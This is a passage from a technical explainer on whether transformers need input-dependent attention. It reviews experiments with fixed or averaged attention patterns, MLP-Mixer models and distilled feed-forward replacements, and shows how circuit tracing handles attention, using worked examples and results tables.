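2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one. The head's values, the MLPs and everything else stayed as they were.
3. They measured how much the probability of the correct token rose, repeated this for every head, and kept the 16 heads with the largest effects.
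4. They replaced the patterns of several of these heads together.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. No single head was enough. The string task needed both a head that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy. Together these form an induction head. Results were similar for completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

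The earlier checkpoint's MLPs and value matrices could therefore already do nearly everything the task required, once the right information arrived. However, Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested, which makes the recovery look better than it would on a new prompt. Different prompts of the same kind shared more heads than expected by chance, but the average overlap was only 23 percent.

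The experiment also doesn't show that a fixed pattern would be enough. The recorded patterns came from running the later model on the same prompt, so they already contained the result of its search.

### Learning from examples in the input

Several of these tasks involve in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Tong and Pehlevan showed that in-context learning does not require attention. In their regression task, each example is a list of eight numbers, x, and a label, y. The label is a weighted sum of the eight numbers plus some noise, and the weights are new for every input. The model must predict the label for one more x.

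The flattened MLP, MLP-Mixer and transformer all came close to the best possible error, but the flattened MLP fell behind on long inputs. With more than 26 examples in the input, it did little better than always answering zero, while the Mixer stayed near the best possible error.

A calculation with a single input number per example shows why static mixing suits this task. Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 6, and the query is x = 4. Each example's position computes x² and xy, which gives 1 and 3 at the first position and 4 and 12 at the second. A static layer sums these across positions to get 5 and 15. An MLP at the query's position divides 15 by 5 to get the weight, 3, and multiplies it by 4 to get 12. Every example contributes in the same way, so the model doesn't need to select among them.

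With eight numbers per example, the best estimate depends on only 44 sums, however many examples there are. By contrast, in associative recall under a causal mask, the amount of information to deliver grows with every pair.

Tong and Pehlevan's classification task does involve a search. The input contains eight labeled points from two clusters, and the model must give the label of the cluster that a ninth point belongs to. All three architectures learned this almost perfectly, and at low compute the flattened MLP did slightly better than the transformer. But the model has only two clusters to choose between, and neither the MLP nor the Mixer has a causal mask, so both can compare the ninth point with every example directly. In a version with new clusters for every input, all three got stuck guessing between the two labels when there were 16 or more examples.

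### Fixed length and fixed layout

The flattened MLP's success depends on how Tong and Pehlevan arrange the input. Each example occupies a fixed slot, its label has a fixed place beside it, and the query always comes last. The first layer has separate weights for every number, so the same weights always receive, say, the label of the third example. Positions in text aren't fixed like this, since one example may take five tokens and the next 50, and an extra word at the start moves everything after it into slots with different weights.

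Tong and Pehlevan got much the same results when they varied the number of examples and filled the unused slots with zeros. The method therefore needs a maximum length and a slot for each item, but not a fixed number of examples.

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained one flattened MLP on inputs with 5 to 40 examples. It improved when they trained it on more problems, but not when each input contained more examples, which sometimes made it worse. A transformer improved in both cases. Their MLP had only one hidden layer, so a deeper one might do better, but Tong and Pehlevan's deeper networks also had trouble with long inputs.

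The MLP did benefit from extra examples once Abedsoltan and colleagues also gave it, as input, an average of the examples weighted by their similarity to the query. This average is a simple form of attention with no trained parameters.

Abedsoltan and colleagues' finding applies to networks with flattened inputs, although they describe it as a limit of MLPs. They did not test a Mixer. In Tong and Pehlevan's experiments, the best possible error fell as the number of examples grew, and the Mixer stayed close to it, so the Mixer must have been using the examples.

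Transformers can rely on a fixed layout too. In another of Tong and Pehlevan's tasks, the model receives five points on a circle and must identify the one closest to a sixth. After training on points in clockwise order, neither the MLP nor the transformer performed well when the same kind of points came in random order.

### Fixed positions and positions found by content

Across these experiments, the best predictor of how well static mixing does is whether the positions to combine are the same for every input.

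| Task | Which positions must the model combine? | Result for networks without input-dependent mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit addition | The same digits every time | MixiT: 100%, standard transformer: 98.58% |
| Linear map | The same bits every time | MLP-Mixer learns about ten times faster than a transformer |
| Regression from examples | All of them, in the same way | MLP-Mixer close to the best possible error |
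| Cellular automata | The same three distances every time, and possibly earlier matches | MLP-Mixer worse than a transformer |
| Key-value retrieval | Wherever the matching key is | MixiT: 11.24%, standard transformer: 100% |
| Up to three hops | A new match at each hop | Positional transformer worse, but better with more layers |
| Smallest value among named categories | Wherever the names match | Positional transformer better on new names and larger values |

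An MLP can learn to compare the contents of two symbols when it doesn't have to find them first. Tong and Pehlevan trained a flattened MLP to judge whether two symbols were the same, always putting them in the same two positions, and tested it on symbols it had not seen in training. With more than about 4,000 symbols in the task, it was almost always right.

The last line of the table shows that static mixing can sometimes handle a search too. But that test had no causal mask and only one instruction to answer, and neither condition holds for a language model. Separating MixiT's two handicaps would require testing learned static mixing on recall under a causal mask with everything else held equal, and no experiment here does that.

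## Replacing and tracing attention in trained transformers

Training a network without attention can show what a network can learn with static mixing, but it is poor evidence of what attention does in a transformer, because two networks can reach similar scores in different ways, as Badger's experiments suggest. To learn what attention does in a particular transformer, researchers have to change something inside it and measure the effect.

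During training, a network can also adapt to fixed attention patterns. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) describes language models that compute their queries and keys from one fixed passage, so the attention patterns are the same for every input. The rest of the model learns to work with those patterns, whereas the other layers of an ordinary transformer have learned to work with ones that vary.

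In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads in a 124-million-parameter language model. Perplexity rose by about 0.7 percent when they did this between 25 and 60 percent of the way through training, and by 8.2 percent when they did it after training. A model can therefore learn to work with fixed patterns in those heads, even though a finished model depends much more on their variation.

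### Average patterns in BERT and similar encoders

In an early test on trained text encoders, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced each head's attention weights with fixed ones, computed by averaging its attention patterns entry by entry over many texts. For example, if position 5 puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on positions 4 and 1 in one text, and 0.4 and 0.6 in another, its fixed weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The values still come from the input, so the head still mixes information between positions, but its weights no longer depend on the input.

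Hassid and colleagues did this in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, at two sizes each. They left the other weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the models' internal vectors for each of six tasks. Fixing every attention pattern lowered scores by 8 percent on average, while fixing half of them usually made little difference. Models with higher original scores lost more.

A small loss in performance could mean that average patterns can largely replace attention, or that the tasks need little mixing between tokens. A control experiment separates these explanations by using the identity matrix as the attention pattern, so that each position attends only to itself and the whole model processes each position separately. The table gives results for the base-sized RoBERTa. Named-entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organizations.

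| Attention pattern | Named entities | Parts of speech | CoLA | SST-2 | MNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Average over many inputs | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Weights that shrink with distance | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Identity (no mixing) | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The step from the identity pattern to the average measures what static mixing contributes, and the step from the average to the original measures what computing the weights from the input adds. For named entities, these steps are 0.34 and 0.03, so nearly all the benefit comes from static mixing. "Washington" can be a person or a place, and the words next to it often indicate which. On CoLA, which tests grammar, the steps are 0.27 and 0.16. On MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences, they are 0.06 and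 0.09, so input-dependent weights contribute more than static mixing. gMLP also trailed the transformer on MNLI.

The identity pattern removes all mixing only in the two word-labeling tasks, where the classifier receives one token's vectors at a time. In the other four, the classifier combines the tokens' vectors, which may be why SST-2 accuracy is still 0.80 without mixing inside the model.

The drop also varies widely between tasks around the 8 percent average. Hassid and colleagues report that no drop exceeds 20 percent, but RoBERTa's CoLA score in the table falls by about a third.

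Performance fell more when the models predicted masked words, their original training task. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, from about 2. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity grew by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are too specialized in this task to adapt to the change. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, so its rise may have been smaller because its predictions were already worse. For understanding what attention does in these models, their original task seems at least as relevant as a classifier trained afterward.

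About 40 percent of the averaged patterns put most of their weight on the special markers that begin a text or separate its parts. Hassid and colleagues moved the separator to the same position in every input, which helped the fixed patterns because they always put their weight on the same positions. An average is only one possible fixed pattern, though. When they trained the patterns together with the classifier, starting from the averages, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.72 on MNLI and from 0.31 to 0.34 on CoLA.

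### Fixed patterns in language models that generate text

Many heads in newer models also have patterns that hardly change. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examined attention maps from Gemma-3-4B, Google's text generator. In most heads, tokens attended mainly to the first token or to themselves, and this tended to hold whatever the input. Heads that attend to the first token may be doing very little, since surplus attention often goes there. The maps were inspected by eye, so these observations don't show how much worse the model would perform with fixed patterns.

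Li and colleagues measured this loss while training continued. Halfway through training, they ranked their model's 144 heads by how much each head's pattern varied from text to text. They replaced the patterns that varied least with averages, then trained the rest of the model as before.

| Model | Perplexity increase, 25% of heads fixed | Perplexity increase, 50% of heads fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 0.77% | 2.49% |
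| 1 billion parameters | 0.51% | 2.03% |

Position explains nearly everything in these average patterns. Li and colleagues described each pattern with two lists of numbers, one for how strongly the head favors each absolute position and one for how strongly it favors each distance. Replacing the full matrices with these lists changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014 percent.

In a separate comparison, fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.66 percent, while removing the same heads entirely raised it by 0.81 percent. The model can therefore learn to do almost as well without these heads, so a small increase in perplexity after fixing heads doesn't prove that the fixed heads do much useful mixing. The choice of heads also matters, because fixing a random quarter, with the same number in each layer, raised perplexity by about 1.3 percent.

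The fixed heads made a larger difference in a test of associative recall. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the small model on texts with eight key-value pairs and then tested them with 64 pairs. The version with a quarter of its heads fixed answered 54.4 percent correctly, compared with 26.2 to 29.0 percent for ordinary attention and for models with a quarter of their heads removed. In another experiment, they fixed the heads earlier in training and the lead was smaller, with 28.3 percent correct compared with 23.5 percent for ordinary attention. Three quarters of the heads could still search by content, so these results don't show that static mixing can do recall on its own.

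Li and colleagues also fixed heads in the trained model Qwen3-4B, without further training. Fixing 10 percent of the heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 points, and fixing 20 or 30 percent lowered it more.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, intervened on every head at once, using averages for pairs of tokens instead of pairs of positions. For each head, they measured how strongly one token, such as "was", attends on average to another, such as "October", and what "October" sends on average. For a new text, they looked up the averages for its tokens and rescaled the attention weights to add up to 1. The weights therefore depend on which tokens are present, but not on their order or on what earlier layers have computed about them.

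They tested this on three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training. The replacement covered the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up about 65 percent of the text. During the first 100 training steps it made almost no difference, even though the models' loss fell by more than 3. It began to hurt performance after about step 128, and the harm grew steeply while induction heads were forming and kept growing until the end of training.

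The early result is not very surprising, because the heads still spread their attention about as evenly as they did at random initialization, so there was no selective attention to lose. At the end of training, the larger models were clearly better when intact, but all three had similar losses with average attention. Most of the larger models' advantage therefore depends on context-specific information that the averages leave out. This agrees with the finding that better encoders lose more, and with the Pythia experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, in which copying later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint gave it most of an ability it lacked.

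The loss after such a replacement is an imperfect measure of how much information attention carries, because it also includes the disruption caused when later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. This may be part of the reason why fixing heads harms performance so much more after training than during it.

### Training feed-forward networks to copy attention

Bozic, Dordevic and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Attention*, replaced whole attention layers with feed-forward networks. They started with a small trained translation model that has six encoder layers to process the source sentence and six decoder layers to write the translation. They recorded the input and output of each attention layer, then used distillation, training a network with one hidden layer to produce the same output from the same input.

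The replacements are flattened networks, so the proof about position-wise MLPs does not apply to them. In the encoder, each one receives a whole sentence, padded to 50 tokens. With 128 channels per token, it takes in 6,400 numbers and outputs 6,400. The networks have between 320,000 and 41 million parameters each, compared with 60,000 in an original attention layer.

The following are BLEU scores averaged over four translation directions. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

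| Attention layers replaced | Smallest networks | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Encoder self-attention | 21.5 | 28.6 |
| Decoder self-attention | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Both kinds of self-attention | 20.2 | 28.0 |
| Cross-attention | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| All attention | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The largest networks almost perfectly copied self-attention, which moves information within one sentence, but no network copied cross-attention well, which brings information from the source sentence into the translation. Bozic and colleagues suggest that their networks were too simple to capture the interaction between two sequences. Another possible reason is that the decoder gets information from the source sentence only through cross-attention, so it can't compensate for errors there. When a replacement for self-attention is poor, the skip connection still preserves each token's own vector.

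Another of their tests shows the importance of the skip connection. The network had to reproduce it as well as the attention. A network with 320,000 weights has room for only about 25 hidden units between its 6,400 inputs and 6,400 outputs, too few to pass a whole sentence through, and BLEU fell to 0.7. The largest networks still reached 27.4.

Bozic and colleagues conclude that transformers do not necessarily need attention. Their results support this for self-attention in short sentences, but the replacements used nearly 700 times as many parameters per layer. Longer texts would require far more. A network with 3,200 hidden units, as in their largest, would need about 5 billion weights to replace one attention layer of 2.4 million in the smallest GPT-2, which has 1,024 positions and 768 channels. The replacements also learned from a trained attention layer, and Bozic and colleagues say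 current methods cannot train such models from scratch.

Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) later tried more compact replacements for attention in *From Sparsity to Simplicity*. They used DeiT, the image transformer that Liu, Dai and colleagues compared with gMLP, and replaced its attention with Mamba modules or LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, each running over the patches in both directions. They trained only the new modules. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the base-sized model.

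| Layers replaced | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| First three | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Fourth to sixth | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Seventh to ninth | 81.1 | 74.9 |
| Last three | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| All twelve | 79.7 | 73.8 |

Mamba modules replaced the last three layers without any loss in performance. Ren and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, since attention in the late layers concentrates on fewer patches and should be easier to imitate. That is plausible, but errors in an early layer also pass through more of the network before they reach the output. With Mamba, only the last three layers stand out as easier to replace, and replacing the first three hurts performance less than replacing the middle ones.

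Both kinds of module let the input affect how information moves between positions. The results therefore show that some attention layers have simpler substitutes, but they don't show that static mixing could replace those layers.

### How circuit tracing uses the asymmetry

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead left attention in place and replaced the MLPs, to trace how a language model arrives at an answer. They trained a large set of units called features to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Only a few features are active at any position, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as the name "Sally".

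Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one position and adds its output at the same position, in the same layer and later ones. This is possible because the MLPs that the features replace process each position separately. Every link between features at different positions therefore runs through attention. If MLPs could combine positions, the features would have to as well, and a link between different positions could run through either kind of layer. Features at the same position can affect each other directly or through heads that attend to their own position.

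Ameisen and colleagues graph these links for a given prompt by running the model on it and freezing the attention patterns at their resulting values. The strength of each link can then be calculated by multiplication and addition. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, a head puts a weight of 0.4 on its position, and W_OV passes the feature on to a later one with a strength of 1.5. The link contributes 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. If several heads link the two features, their contributions are added together.

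In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph links "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features at the end of the prompt that promote the letters D, A and G.

The features are an imperfect copy of the MLPs. In a small 18-layer model, the largest set of features gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50 percent of test prompts, excluding prompts where the model was very confident. For the graphs, the researchers therefore add the remaining error back at each point, which makes the output match exactly on the prompt they are studying. This doesn't guarantee that the features work the way the MLPs do, so they also change features and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The graph predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but its predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

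### What frozen patterns leave out

The link of strength 1.2 takes the attention weight of 0.4 as given. The graph shows what moves from one position to another but not why the head attended there, which is sometimes the most important part. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph links this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that word. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

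Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up the attention scores. The score x_i W_QK x_j^T multiplies the vectors at two positions, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. For example, if x_i = 2a + b and x_j = c + 3d, the score is

2(a W_QK c^T) + 6(a W_QK d^T) + b W_QK c^T + 3(b W_QK d^T)

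If only a and d interact, with a W_QK d^T = 0.5, the whole score of 3 comes from that pair.

They also calculated how much each head contributes to each link. They used features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. Otherwise the number of possible routes through the heads would grow exponentially. But with this approach, links through the MLPs are no longer linear.

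In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that retrieve the name give higher attention scores to name tokens, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the earlier "Sally" only where the heads computed their scores, leaving unchanged what the heads could copy from that position. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

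Another example shows that where a model attends can itself be part of its reasoning. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads' attention scores, the heads' attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention patterns would leave out how these heads check whether the color fits.

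The method doesn't yet fully explain where a head attends. The softmax weighs each position's score against the others, so a head may attend to one word because the scores for the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but they have to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

### Inferring what MLPs and attention do

If changing one word alters a standard transformer's output at a later position, attention must have carried the effect at some point. This follows from the proof about position-wise MLPs, whatever the model has learned. State-space layers in hybrid models can also carry the effect, as can some mixture-of-experts routers.

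MLPs can still contribute to the effect, because an MLP can change the vector at the sending position, which influences both what a later head sends and how strongly it attends there. The worked example from the first section shows both influences. Suppose an MLP has changed the vector at position 1 from (1, 0) to (2, 0), so the head's output at position 3 is (1.2, 0.6). We can remove the MLP's contribution in two ways.

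| At position 3 | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| With the MLP's contribution | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (1.2, 0.6) |
| Without it, weights kept as they were | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Without it, weights computed again | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) |

The second channel changes only when the head recomputes its weights, so an experiment that freezes the attention patterns would miss that part of the MLP's effect.

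*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses the same distinction to study attention heads. It records all attention weights in a normal run, then removes a head while keeping the recorded weights in the rest of the model. The results were similar to those from removing the head and letting later attention weights change. The banana example shows that the two methods can give different results on other tasks.

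For the same reason, a missing link in a graph with frozen patterns doesn't prove that a word had no influence. In the graph for the "DAG" example, "National" has almost no effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend.

A small effect from removing one head also doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it, because other heads can take over. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3 and 10 percent of all heads to stop the model from finding the name. When they froze the patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.
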